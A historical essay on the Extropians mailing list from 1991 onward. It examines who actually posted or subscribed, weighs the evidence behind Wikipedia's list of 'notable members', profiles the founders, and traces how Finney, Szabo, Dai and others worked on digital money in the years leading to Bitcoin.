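# The Extropians Mailing List: Who Took Part and Where They Went Next

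## What the Extropians list was and how we know who was on it

The Extropians mailing list was an email discussion group, begun in 1991, for people who expected technology to transform human life and mostly looked forward to it. The Extropy Institute, a small non-profit in California, ran it. Its posters argued about aging, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, digital money and life without governments, and some of them went on to found or shape the organizations that now study the dangers of very capable AI. Writers on that history therefore often name famous people who were "on the list," and they are only partly right about who was.

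To join the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s, a person emailed a one-line command to a program called Majordomo, which added their address to its list of subscribers. The program sent every subscriber a copy of any message or reply sent to the list's address. People used such lists for much of what they would later do on web forums and in group chats. Others could see who wrote messages but not who only read them, which causes most of the difficulty in establishing who took part.

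### What Extropians believed

A reporter for The Observer (1995) visited a crowded Extropian gathering in an apartment in Culver City, California, and found a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. They took their name from "extropy," a term meant as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. An Extropian in the strict sense was someone who shared the principles of the institute that Max More, a British-born philosopher, had founded with Tom W. Bell.

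More revised those principles many times. The version he posted to the list in July 1996, *The Extropian Principles*, had five. Boundless Expansion meant seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and eventually expansion into the rest of the universe. Self-Transformation meant improving one's own mind and body, by experiment if necessary. Dynamic Optimism meant acting to bring about a better future instead of waiting for one. Intelligent Technology meant using science to overcome biological limits. Spontaneous Order, the political principle, meant preferring markets and voluntary arrangements to central authority. More wrote that humanity was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" toward a system of independent agents whose plans the market would coordinate. His reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*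 and Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.

This creed contains little about danger. More favored "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies," but in the same sentence he refused to let caution hold back progress. Artificial intelligence appears between electronic communications and neuroscience in a long list of things that would speed up the transformation.

More called Extropianism a transhumanist philosophy. *Transhumanism* is the broader view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Many Extropians were also interested in the *singularity*, a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future change too fast or too deeply to foresee. In the best-known statement of the idea, *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that technology was about to create such intelligence,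 and that the change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. More was less definite, and described the singularity as something "some of us" foresaw. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. *Cryonics* is the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival. In his principles, More calls it "biostasis" and treats it as an interim measure until medicine can do better.

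### The magazine, the institute and the list

*The Subculture*, a draft chapter of *The Genesis Book*, dates the magazine *Extropy* to 1988 and the Extropy Institute to 1990. The list started a year later. In March 1997, More posted *Extropy Institute information* (1997) for subscribers who had not seen the new membership rates. By then the institute also had a members' newsletter, *Exponent*, and a series of conferences called EXTRO. Membership cost $30 a year in the United States and included the newsletter and discounts on conferences and back issues. *Extropy* had reached its seventeenth issue and was about to move to the web. More described the list as the institute's most popular service.

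The magazine *Extropy*, the conferences and the mailing list reached different people. Someone could read the magazine without an email account, and a conference speaker might never have seen the list. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who profiled the movement in *The Extropian Creed* (2000), put the magazine's subscribers at several thousand.

### Five private years

The list was private until the summer of 1996. Subscribers paid to belong, and nobody could forward a message without its writer's permission. That August, somebody asked whether the old list had a web archive. Tim Freeman, another subscriber, thought no archive would ever become public, because whoever posted it would have to get permission from a great many people or be blamed for not asking. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, concluded that "anything of value that happened on that list is essentially lost."

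Freeman could only guess at the reasons for the rule, because someone who knew them had refused to tell him. The rule let people speak with some confidence that their employers would not hear of it, and some subscribers believed that a private list could circulate copyrighted articles without "publishing" them. He also suspected that someone had once tried to sell the list's archives on AMIX, a defunct online marketplace for information, but said this was a guess. More was puzzled that anyone had refused to explain the rule. "There's no secrecy involved," More (1996) replied, and proposed that old subscribers repost the messages they thought most valuable. In a separate answer the same day, More (1996) said that there was no archive for the first five years.

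In June 1999 a longtime subscriber told the list that its early days had not been archived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence a year later, replied largely in capital letters and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria (Yudkowsky, 1999). More (1999) told him to relax, saying that he had "practically all of it" going back to 1991 or 1992 and believed at least a couple of other people did too.

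The early list had no public archive, though private copies existed as of 1999. In 2006 Hal Finney, a cryptographer and regular contributor to the list, was still writing that its policy of "quasi-secrecy" had deprived the world of much of the early discussion. Giulio Prisco, a list member since the 1990s, quotes him in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*.

Some fragments of the list did reach outsiders. In June 1994 a subscriber forwarded its traffic statistics to the cypherpunks, a neighboring mailing list devoted to privacy through cryptography. *Extropians List Statistics* (Wilson, 1994) covers a quiet stretch from late May to early June, with 24 messages from 21 posters, one of which was the list's administrative address. An account at the University of Southern California, where More was a doctoral student, supplied 18 percent of the text, more than any other. These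 figures are good evidence about those few days, but they don't show who was reading. For most of the years before 1996, historians have to rely on the magazine, press reports, fragments like this one and people's memories.

### The public archive

The public archive begins on July 25, 1996, when More announced that the list had moved to a new server. It holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors, according to a 2026 count. With extropy-chat, the list's continuation, the total is about 256,000 messages. The official extropy-chat archive starts in October 2003, as Prisco notes in Turing Church, and volunteers keep a separate collection for 1996 to 2003.

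For years search engines missed most of the older material because the site that hosted it disallowed indexing. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had taken part in the list, noticed this while reading Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk and opportunity, and put up a searchable copy. A few exchanges also survive elsewhere. The economist Robin Hanson kept a selection of posts from a September 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity on his university web page. One of them, by Finney (1998), still has a header showing that it was sent to the Extropians' address.

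The archive's figures are approximate. Max More wrote from at least three addresses between 1994 and 2000, so a count of authors can exceed the number of people. Some dates are also wrong. *Extropians*, the index to the August 2000 folder, lists 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' computers had the wrong date. Even allowing for these errors, the folder averages more than fifty messages a day, far busier than that stretch in 1994, which had 24 messages.

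From 1996 on, the list had far more than 100 people on it, and a typical participant was someone the public has never heard of. The writer Jules Evans, in a passage reproduced on the blog Roughly Daily, describes an obscure list with "only about 100 people" on it, among them most of the famous names of later futurism. His figure may be fair for some point in the list's private years, but not for the later period.

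### Posters, subscribers and associates

Much of the confusion about the list comes from the different meanings of "member." A *poster* wrote to the list, and the posts are the proof. A *subscriber* received the list but may never have posted, so the evidence has to be a statement from that person or from someone who ran or knew the list. An *associate* advised the institute, wrote for its magazine or spoke at its events. Many people fit more than one description, but each description needs its own evidence.

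A person could become associated with the institute without using the list. In July 2000 a subscriber was surprised to see Bart Kosko, an engineer known for his work on fuzzy logic, on its advisory council. More (2000) explained that he and Bell had met Kosko at their graduate seminar, where Kosko gave a guest lecture, and that Kosko had later spoken at the second EXTRO conference.

Posting did not make anyone an Extropian either. In May 1998, More announced in *META* (1998) that the list would split in two, with one half for institute members and the other, the direct descendant of the existing list, welcoming "member and non-member, Extropian, non-Extropian, and anti-Extropian alike." Yudkowsky, for example, was posting by November 1996, when he directed readers of *Nanotechnology* to his own web page for answers about the future. Yet in early 1998 he sounded like a sympathetic outsider,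 writing about "the 'Extropians'" in the third person and in quotation marks, as a distinct culture whose enthusiasm might help bring about the singularity (Yudkowsky 1998).

### Wikipedia's eleven "notable members"

Most readers will get their roster from Wikipedia's article *Extropianism*, which in March 2026 named eleven "notable members" of the list. Its editors cite a source for each name, but many of the sources appeared long after the events they describe. For six of the eleven, they cite an excerpt from Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that *Wired* ran in May 2025. It is the only source for Hanson, Yudkowsky, Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil.

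Better evidence exists for some of them. The table covers eight of the names; Julian Assange, Minsky and Kurzweil need more room.

| Name | Source on Wikipedia | Best evidence, and its date |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Articles from 2023 and 2025 | The 2023 article, about an old email of his to the list; Hanson also mentions him in the 1998 debate, in a passage that Finney quoted |
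| Wei Dai, cryptographer | Book from 2019 | First-hand account by a fellow member, written in 2014, in Turing Church |
| Eric Drexler, nanotechnologist | *Wired* article from 1994 | The same article, from the private years |
| Hal Finney, cryptographer | *Wired* article from 2014 | His own posts, including one of September 7, 1998 |
| Robin Hanson, economist | *Wired* excerpt from 2025 | His words in the 1998 debate, as Finney quoted them in reply |
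| Todd Huffman, entrepreneur | Profile in *Cryonics* magazine, 2012 | The same profile |
| Nick Szabo, computer scientist | *Reason* article from 2024 | First-hand account by a fellow member, written in 2014, in Turing Church |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist | *Wired* excerpt from 2025 | His own posts, from November 1996 on |

We can be fairly confident that Dai and Szabo posted to the list, since Prisco names both among the experts who supplied technical detail in its discussions of cryptography. But he was writing in 2014, when memories had faded. When he asked the list for recollections, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that he remembered little about the discussions except that they were often extensive. The evidence in the table is weakest for Huffman and Drexler. Drexler clearly influenced Extropians, since his books are on More's reading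 list, but that doesn't show that he was on the mailing list.

Two messages from 2000 show that Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, posted to the list. In February, Assange (2000) asked whether there was a moderated or filtered version without the paranoiacs, the Area 51 enthusiasts and the home guides to altering one's sex organs. In November, More introduced a temporary rule that people outside the institute had to give their true name and a verifiable telephone number before posting. Assange (2000), in *Approval Procedure*, objected that demanding identification amounted to demanding the power to retaliate. He added that he had given up on the list "long ago" and now read a version that another participant filtered. These messages fit Prisco's recollection, in Turing Church, that Assange "lurked, and occasionally participated". Wikipedia cites extropy-chat's archive for January 2006,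 which is later than either message.

Minsky, the MIT computer scientist who helped found the field of AI, gave the keynote address at the institute's second conference, in Santa Monica in June 1995, as More recorded in the 1997 leaflet, which makes him an associate. His name turns up on the list in messages that other people wrote. *Machines Must Use Their Common Sense* (Molloy, 2001) passed along a news story about him in September 2001. The best-known episode linking him to a list regular took place in person, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, in the fall of 2000. To correct rumors about the incident, Yudkowsky (2001) told the list in *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he had tried to answer a point in Minsky's talk, and that Minsky had asked for him to be taken away from the microphone. The post is evidence that the two men moved in overlapping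 circles, but not that Minsky read or wrote to the list.

Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, lacks even the conference link. Subscribers discussed his books and shared his interviews. The February 2001 message *Kurzweil Predicts* consists largely of his views on technology and the stock market, but someone else sent it. Goertzel counted Kurzweil, along with Minsky and Drexler, among the well-known names behind the movement, but he was describing intellectual influence. A 2025 article is weak evidence that Kurzweil took part in the list in the 1990s.

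Either man could have subscribed without ever posting, or posted during the list's private years. If More still has his copy of the early list, it might show whether either of them posted then.

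## 1988 to 1991: the people who founded the journal, the institute and the list

According to the surviving records, Max More and Tom W. Bell started the magazine *Extropy* and then the Extropy Institute, and Perry Metzger started the mailing list.

### The magazine

More was still called Max O'Connor when he left Britain. In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) profiled him for The Observer as a builder's son from Bristol who had sketched rocket boots as a boy and filled a book with superpowers he had invented. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, where he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics organization. According to Live Forever Club's profile *Max More*, he joined in 1986 as Alcor's 67th member and founded its British branch the same year.

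In 1987 he won a fellowship to study for a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California (USC) and moved to Los Angeles, according to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*. He took the name More to express his aim "always to improve, never to be static." Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page listing the contents of the magazine's issues 2 to 17, credits Max T. O'Connor up to issue 5 and Max More from issue 6.

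At USC he met Bell, another graduate student, who shared his libertarian politics and sometimes wrote as Tom Morrow or T.O. Morrow. Bell supplied the magazine's title. He told the list in October 1997 that he had coined "extropy" in January 1988 while researching the interpretation of entropy in terms of information. He wanted a word for movement toward greater information, and "negentropy" already had a narrow technical meaning. He did not claim to be the first to combine the two roots, and Diane Duane had used the word in a 1983 *Star Trek* novel, *The Wounded Sky*, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*.

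According to Goertzel, the first issue of *Extropy* came out in August or September 1988. More once gave the year as 1989 in a message to the list, then thanked a subscriber for correcting him. The print run was 50 photocopies, which More and Bell gave to anyone who would take them. In June 2001, when subscribers discussed why *Wired* had thrived and *Extropy* had not, More blamed money. *Wired* had launched with advertisements on the sides of Los Angeles buses, while *Extropy* could not pay its writers. More, who had produced four small magazines before, dealt with printers and distributors himself and disliked it.

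Reboil describes More as the magazine's founder and editor, which understates Bell's role. Bell wrote the editorials in issues 3, 4 and 5, and More took over only with issue 6. The two men wrote or co-wrote 24 of the 37 items listed for issues 2 to 5, on subjects including monogamy, psychedelic drugs, anarchism and what is wrong with death. By issue 12 they accounted for two of the nine items, and most of the rest came from people who appear later in this history.

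The magazine covered artificial intelligence early, mainly as a technical subject. In issue 4, Simon D. Levy began a seven-part series on "neurocomputing" that covered perceptrons (a simple early kind of neural network), self-organizing networks, artificial life and genetic algorithms. The movement also set out its creed in these issues. Bell and More published an "Extropian Declaration" in issue 5, and in issue 6 More published the first version of his Extropian Principles and an essay called "Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy." The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, but *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom 2005) credits More with the first definition in its modern sense.

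### The institute's date and its founders

Published accounts date the founding of the Extropy Institute to either 1990 or 1992. Reason, the Lifeboat Foundation and Munk Debates' speaker biography *Max More* give 1990. Bostrom and IEET's history of the movement's politics, *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, give 1992.

The institute's own early documents suggest that it was founded in 1992. *Extropy Institute*, a notice that More (1997) posted to the list, describes a tax-exempt educational corporation "founded in 1992 as an outgrowth of the Extropy journal." Issue 9 of the magazine carried More's article "Extropy Institute (ExI) Launches," and issue 10 appeared in early 1993, which is consistent with that date. The Lifeboat Foundation's chronology is also questionable elsewhere, since it dates the institute's first conference to 1992, two years before the first one that Goertzel and the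 IEET history record. More and Bell may already have been using the name informally in 1990, but none of these accounts describes this.

If 1992 is right, the mailing list is about a year older than the institute that ran it.

*Reason* also names a third founding member, FM-2030, an Iranian-American writer originally named Fereidoun M. Esfandiary. He expected humanity to conquer death by about 2030, the year he would turn 100. He had taught future studies at the New School in New York in the 1960s, and *Reason* describes him as a colleague of More's at USC. He certainly influenced the group. *Extropy* reviewed his book *Are You a Transhuman?* in issue 4 and profiled him in issue 15, in 1995.

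The case for calling FM-2030 a founder is thin, though. Bostrom, the IEET history and the Lifeboat Foundation all name only More and Bell, and FM-2030 is not named as a contributor to the magazine until issue 15. Reason's article is also unreliable about who belonged to the early circle. It counts the physicist Richard Feynman among the magazine's subscribers, but he died in February 1988, months before the first issue. Issue 13 has a humorous piece by a Carl Feynman, which is the name of the physicist's son, and that may explain the mix-up. FM-2030 may have been a founding member in the sense of an early and honored one, but the accounts agree only on More and Bell as founders.

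The new institute had almost no money. More later contrasted it with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group whose first directors were wealthy. When McClellan visited in 1995, its office was an upstairs room in More's apartment in Marina del Rey, and More admitted it was barely getting by. The institute had about 360 paid-up members, and about 500 more people followed the mailing list. In November 1997 it charged ordinary members $95 a year and students $30. Paid membership peaked while the magazine was still in print and had not recovered by 2001.

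### Perry Metzger and the list

Perry Metzger appears to have founded the list, but by 2001 even some regular posters did not know this. That spring, friends in New York told one of them, Jim Fehlinger, about Metzger, an acquaintance who talked about living forever as calmly as other people talk about buying a car. Fehlinger (2001), in *Diminishing degrees of separation*, reported that he searched the archive and found a single message from Metzger, sent in 1997, which in effect asked why the subscribers weren't all rich if they were so smart. He admitted that he would have taken Metzger for "an out-and-out nut case" if Metzger had told him over dinner that he had founded the list, but with a better search tool he later found old messages indicating that Metzger had.

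More confirmed it within two hours, writing, "Yes, Perry started the Extropians list." He had already said so unprompted in June 1999, while explaining why so many early participants had gone quiet. He wrote then that Metzger "first started this list" and had been one of the most prolific posters on the whole internet at the time. As the institute's president, More had no obvious reason to credit someone else, so these two messages are strong evidence that Metzger started the list.

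The list probably started in 1991. The 1997 notice gives that year, and in 2001 More referred readers to the 1991 entry in the institute's official history. In 1999 he had spoken of the list's "seven years," which would put its start in 1992, but he was probably rounding.

Metzger left the list in early 1994. More's version was that he had gone "cold turkey."

### The first circle

Many of the early members came through cryonics. Max More had signed up for cryonic preservation before he came to California. Keith Henson, another cryonics advocate, wrote for issue 2 with Arel Lucas. Their article in issue 7, "A Memetic Approach to 'Selling' Cryonics," drew on memetics, the study of how ideas spread by copying. Others came through libertarian politics. The philosopher John Hospers, the Libertarian Party's first presidential candidate, had a letter to the editors in issue 2 and contributed to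 a forum in issue 5.

These early contributors count only as associates, since the first few issues came out before there was a list to post to.

David Krieger arrived slightly later, with a book review in issue 8, and became the magazine's main interviewer. His subjects included the software designer Mark Miller and Roy Walford, a physician who studied aging. By 1995 he was living with two other Extropians in a house they called the Exclave, in Sunnyvale in Silicon Valley. One of the two, Romana Machado, worked at Apple and had released a free program for hiding encrypted messages. The housemates appeared regularly on local talk radio and were writing a book about extropy called *Frequently Questioned Answers*. Californian Extropians also had an unofficial clubhouse called Nextropia.

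Nancie Clark, an artist who later took the name Natasha Vita-More, came to the circle through her television work. From 1987 to 1993 she produced and presented *Breakthroughs: A TransCentury Update*, a cable program shown in Los Angeles and Telluride, Colorado. Her guests included FM-2030 and More. She and More were a couple by the time McClellan met them, and they married in 1996. She painted large canvases of people in orbit and told McClellan she wanted to project art onto the face of the moon. More later said she had strongly guided the magazine's move toward a livelier look.

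Most outsiders first heard of these people from the journalist Ed Regis. He had already written *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), a humorous book about cryonicists, backyard rocket builders and other enthusiasts, which Levy reviewed for *Extropy*. Regis went to the institute's first conference, in Sunnyvale in 1994, and *Wired* published his article "Meet the Extropians" that October. According to the IEET history, the article made the group far better known. By then the list was about three years old and its founder had left.

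### What the founders did next

None of the four made a career in AI research, though More and Metzger later argued in public about its risks.

More finished his doctorate in 1995 with a dissertation on personal identity, specifically how far someone can change and still be the same person. The institute employed him full-time for a while, at what he called "a pitiful salary." By 1999 he was teaching logic and other classes and working about 80 hours a week. In 2001 he was a senior content architect at ManyWorlds, a business-strategy publisher.

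He then went back to cryonics, which he had taken up as a student. Of the founders, he has stayed closest to the practical side of the original program. Munk Debates says he was president of Alcor from 2011 to 2020, while other biographies start his term in 2010. He was also its chief executive, and since stepping down he has been its ambassador and president emeritus. Live Forever Club lists him as director of communications at Biostasis Technologies, another cryonics organization.

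Bell's later work grew out of a different part of the magazine. He published "Privately Produced Law" in issue 7, then two articles, "Extropia: A Home For Our Hopes" and "The Last Free Place on Earth," about places where people might live under rules they chose. He became a law professor at Chapman University in California and continued with the subject in his book *Your Next Government?*, which covers special economic zones, private communities and other places that take over some of the work of states.

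Metzger, who started the Extropians list, went into business. More had lost touch with him by 2001 but believed he had made plenty of money. Years after Metzger left the list, CryptoCoinsNews identified him as the owner of the Cryptography mailing list, a discussion group for specialists, and quoted his description of himself as a "Systems and Security Geek" and "Transhumanist Market Anarchist."

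The same article calls Metzger an uncompromising Extropian libertarian. More, by contrast, replaced the free-market principle of "spontaneous order" with "open society" in later versions of his principles. Bostrom read this change as More distancing himself from the movement's libertarian beginnings.

Vita-More stayed with transhumanist organizations the longest. In 1997 she designed her best-known work, *Primo Posthuman*, a conceptual whole-body prosthesis. She succeeded More as president of the Extropy Institute and still held the post when Bostrom wrote his history. She later earned a doctorate at the University of Plymouth in Britain, and by 2013 she was a professor at the University of Advancing Technology, according to the notes on the editors in *The Transhumanist Reader*, the anthology she and More published that year. In 2015 she and a co-author reported that nematode worms retained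 a memory after being vitrified (cooled to a glass-like state without forming ice) and revived, a result cryonicists hope to achieve in people.

She also led Humanity+ as chair and executive director before becoming its honorary president in August 2024. Humanity+ traces its origins to the Extropy Institute, but the organization itself descends from the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded separately from the institute in 1998. Its strongest connection to the institute is Vita-More, who helped run both.

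## 1991 to 1996: cryptographers, and the path to cypherpunks and digital money

Two prominent posters, Perry Metzger and Tim May, left the Extropians list at about the same time in early 1994. May, an engineer who had worked at Intel in its early years, already had the cypherpunks mailing list to write on. He and Eric Hughes had called the first meetings of the cypherpunks in 1992. The group wanted to use cryptography to protect people's privacy, above all from governments. According to May (1999), Hugh Daniel did much to arrange the mailing list and John Gilmore hosted it.

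Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, whose designs came close to Bitcoin, all took part in the Extropians list. But most of those designs first appeared elsewhere, in the magazine, on the cypherpunks list or on a small private list.

### Two lists with many of the same people

On Thanksgiving Day, May (1992) described the new cypherpunks group to the Extropians list in *Cypherpunks List (fwd)*. The group had about a hundred subscribers, and several of the active ones were Extropians. Its name began as a pun by Jude Milhon, an editor at the magazine *Mondo 2000*. Hughes and Finney had already written a remailer, a program that forwards email anonymously, and an Extropian named Yanek Martinson was among those working on encryption hardware. May noted that cypherpunks almost never argued about politics, which "may of course be alien to readers of the Extropians list." He then forwarded the message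 to the cypherpunks, apologizing to people on both lists for the duplicate.

Some people confused the Extropians and cypherpunks lists. In September 1993 one subscriber was about to block a tedious thread with a command from the Extropians' software when he noticed that he was reading cypherpunks, where the command did not work.

According to May (1996) in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, the Extropians list carried more messages a day than the cypherpunks list for most of 1993. Late that year, Extropians subscribers were complaining about noise. The list tried rating posters and their posts, and limiting how much each person could write. May thought these measures were worse than the problem. He said only that he and Metzger had left for their own reasons.

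The statistics that Wilson forwarded in June 1994 fit May's account. The 24 messages average about three a day. Only two addresses plainly name their owners, More's at USC and Vincent Cate's at Carnegie Mellon University. Wilson teased May that the list "sure has quieted down since your departure!" One slow stretch is not enough evidence that the two departures caused the decline. By January 1996, two years after he left, May was hearing from others that traffic had fallen below one message a day and that Extropians were putting more energy into the magazine. The list became much busier after it opened to the public that summer.

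May stayed with the cypherpunks and became one of their most prolific writers. According to cryptoanarchy.wiki, he had solved the "alpha particle problem," which made integrated circuits unreliable, while at Intel. He wrote the *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* and the *Cyphernomicon*, a very long FAQ for the cypherpunks list. He died in December 2018, aged 66. Epstein (2018), in *Tim May, Father of 'Crypto Anarchy,' Is Dead at 66*, called him a significant influence on both Bitcoin and WikiLeaks.

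### Finney explains digital cash

Hal Finney was a game developer in California who also worked on PGP, a free program for encrypting email. He posted to the cypherpunks mailing list in its first month, October 1992, according to Bitcoin On Air (2022). In November he wrote there that the computer could be "a tool to liberate and protect people, rather than to control them."

Early in 1993, Finney made this argument to the readers of *Extropy* in *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*. Credit card payments, phone calls and checks all left records, and companies and governments were learning to combine them. Finney did not want privacy laws. He thought governments would enforce them badly and exempt themselves, and that Extropians would reject limits on what private individuals did with information. He preferred the technical approach of David Chaum, a cryptographer who had founded DigiCash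 in Amsterdam.

Chaum's system relies on public-key cryptography, in which each user has a pair of matching keys, one published and one secret. If a published key unlocks a message, then only the holder of the matching secret key can have locked it, so the message in effect carries a signature. Finney described a payment roughly like this:

1. A customer with money in an electronic bank asks for a one-dollar note. The bank takes a dollar from the account and signs a message promising to pay a dollar to whoever presents it. The message has a serial number.
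2. As the customer withdraws the note, a mathematical technique of Chaum's changes the serial number without spoiling the signature. The bank will later be able to tell that the note is genuine, but not who withdrew it.
3. The customer emails the note to a seller, who checks the signature with the bank's published key and forwards the note to the bank.
4. The bank checks that nobody has deposited that serial number before, and credits the seller.

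The last step deals with the main difficulty of digital money, which is that anyone can copy a file and try to spend it twice. It also makes buyers and sellers depend on the bank. Finney admitted that checking with the bank for every payment could be inconvenient, and mentioned more complex systems that avoided this. The dependence on one company turned out to matter more, because DigiCash's currency failed when the company did in 1998.

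In December 1993, Finney (1993) told the cypherpunks that he was also writing software that would let others experiment with digital cash. He noted that one member had already tried to launch a simpler currency, but "there was nothing to spend it on."

### Thornes and digital postage

In 1993 the Extropians set up the Hawthorne Exchange, a market in which people traded shares in one another's reputations. They paid in their own currency, the "thorne," which had a fixed supply. May and Szabo were among the people whose reputations were traded, according to Moneyness (2017), a blog about money. Twenty or thirty reputations had a price above zero, which gave the thorne some value, and people began selling things for thornes, including copies of papers on digital cash. According to *Experiments on Mailing Lists* (1997), a message to the cypherpunks, the market also covered claims about the future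 and general topics, and shares in "crypto anarchy" might have opened at 15 thornes.

In September 1993 Ray Cromwell, who wrote the list's software with Harry Shapiro, outlined a plan to charge subscribers $5 to $10 a year and give each of them an account in electronic money (Cromwell 1993). Subscribers would pay digital postage to send mail, and could also spend the money on the software's special features or trade it on the Exchange. Cromwell suggested using something like Chaum's cash so that the list's managers could not watch who paid whom. The list's services would give the money its value, which would have solved the problem Finney raised that December. Cromwell stressed that the plan was only an idea "on the table," and no surviving message shows that anyone carried it out.

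These experiments are the clearest case of work on digital money from the Extropians list itself. Their technical influence on later designs is hard to find. A thorne was an entry in a market run by an operator, and neither the Exchange nor Cromwell's plan offered a way to do without one.

### Szabo and the self-enforcing contract

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, went to Amsterdam to work for DigiCash. Reboil credits him with four contributions to *Extropy*, including an article about how civilization might spread through space and parts of two group features, one on whether machines could police nanotechnology and another collecting forecasts of the future.

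The forecasts ran in issue 15, the magazine's 1995 issue on digital cash. Its cover showed a banknote for "Fifteen Hayeks" with a portrait of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had argued that private currencies should compete with government currencies. Finney had presented digital cash mainly as a way to protect privacy. According to Reason, More summarized Hayek's argument in this issue and combined it with Finney's, arguing that anonymous digital money would make it hard for governments to tax and control payments, and that competition would restrain inflation. The economist Lawrence White compared electronic cash with existing ways of paying, and Eric Watt Forste reviewed a book on free banking by George Selgin, White's closest ally.

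Szabo's best-known contribution, "Smart Contracts: Building Blocks for Digital Free Markets," appeared in issue 16. A *smart contract* is an agreement that a machine carries out, so the two sides need less trust in each other or in a court. Szabo returned to the subject at the institute's fifth conference in 2001. Turing Church gives an example from that period in which the key to a car bought on credit works only while the buyer keeps up the monthly payments. Programmers later made smart contracts a central feature of Ethereum, a Bitcoin rival.

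List members probably discussed smart contracts too. Anders Sandberg told Prisco in 2014 that he recalled talk of using them to put Bell's idea of privately produced law into practice. Sandberg gave no dates, so the conversations may have come before or after Szabo's article.

### Money made from computing work

Chaum's digital cash needed a bank partly because someone had to decide how much money there was. In the late 1990s, several people proposed tying the money supply to computational work, which no one could easily fake.

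The British cryptographer Adam Back supplied the main ingredient for digital money in March 1997, while trying to stop spam. He had joined the cypherpunks in 1995 and ran a remailer that spammers were abusing. His scheme, Hashcash, required the sender of an email to solve a small mathematical puzzle first. A computer could do this in a few seconds, and the recipient could easily check the answer. The extra work was trivial for an ordinary person but heavy for someone sending hundreds of thousands of messages. Cryptographers now call such an answer a *proof of work*.

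Wei Dai, who studied computer science at the University of Washington and later worked at Microsoft, proposed b-money, a system for creating money through computing effort. Dai posted often to cypherpunks in the mid-1990s but shared so little personal information that May did not know whether Dai was a man or a woman, according to Bitcoin Magazine. On November 26, 1998, Dai announced a new version of PipeNet, a system for anonymous communication, and mentioned b-money almost in passing. Bitcoin Archive's *Wei Dai's original b-money announcement alongside PipeNet 1.1* (1998) reproduces the message.

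Earlier that year Dai had explained the principle to a private list with a parable. An explorer meets a civilization that has never invented coins or notes, where everyone remembers how much money everyone else has. When Alice wants to pay Bob, she shouts that she is giving him a certain number of dollars, and everyone adjusts the two totals.

In b-money, participants broadcast messages over a network instead of shouting, and each kept a set of accounts instead of relying on memory. They used pseudonyms. To create money, someone broadcast the solution to a previously unsolved problem. Crypto.news' *The History Of Bitcoin Part 3* explains that Dai required the solution to have no other use and others to be able to tell easily how much computing it had taken. The participants then credited the solver in proportion to that effort.

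Back replied on December 6. Bitcoin Institute's *Adam Back's b-money critique* (1998) lists seven issues in his message. He proposed minting the coins with Hashcash, and pointed out that faster computers would make them ever cheaper to produce, so the work required per coin should rise over time.

Szabo's version, bit gold, never became working software. A user would start from a public string of digits and use computing time to find a solution that fitted it, then have the solution securely timestamped and enter it in a public register of owners that many computers maintained together. Each solution supplied the starting string for the next puzzle, forming a chain. Szabo described the idea privately from 1998 but, according to The Bitcoin Annotated, first set out the design in public on his blog on December 29, 2005.

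Both designs took shape on libtech, a private list that Szabo ran. By his account, as reported by Blockworks, he and Dai each detailed their ideas there, and the other members included Finney, White and Selgin. Three years earlier, White had written for *Extropy*'s digital-cash issue, and Forste had reviewed Selgin's book in it. Blockworks says libtech was founded in the late 1990s, but in January 1996 May had already named a "lib-tech list" among several offshoots of cypherpunks that had mostly failed. Either the list was older than Blockworks says or Szabo reused the name.

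Finney's design, *reusable proofs of work* (RPOW), came last, in 2004. A Hashcash solution is good for only one email. Finney's system let a user give a solution to a server and receive a signed token. The user could pay somebody with the token, and the recipient exchanged it at the server for a new one. The server kept a record of used tokens so that nobody could spend one twice. People could therefore pass the value of a single piece of computing work from hand to hand. The system still depended on a central server, and it attracted almost no interest. Back was one of the few people who commented on it.

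| Idea | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Finney's explanation of Chaum's digital cash | *Extropy*, issue 10, early 1993 |
| Hawthorne Exchange and the thorne | Extropians list, 1993 |
| Cromwell's digital postage | Meant for the Extropians list; the surviving description is on cypherpunks, September 1993 |
| Szabo's smart contracts | *Extropy*, issue 16, 1996 |
| Back's Hashcash | Cypherpunks, 1997 |
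| Dai's b-money | Libtech, January 1998; cypherpunks, November 1998 |
| Szabo's bit gold | Libtech, 1998; his blog, 2005 |
| Finney's reusable proofs of work | Discussed on cypherpunks and the Cryptography list from 2004 |

The Extropians archive is missing for the period before July 1996, so Szabo or Finney could have tried out early versions of their ideas on the list then. B-money and bit gold are less likely to have started there, because their creators date them to 1998, when the list's archive was public, and both remember a different list as the starting point.

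### What Bitcoin took from them

On October 31, 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto announced Bitcoin on the Cryptography list, which Metzger ran. Metzger had started the Extropians list seventeen years earlier, and its members had imagined this kind of money.

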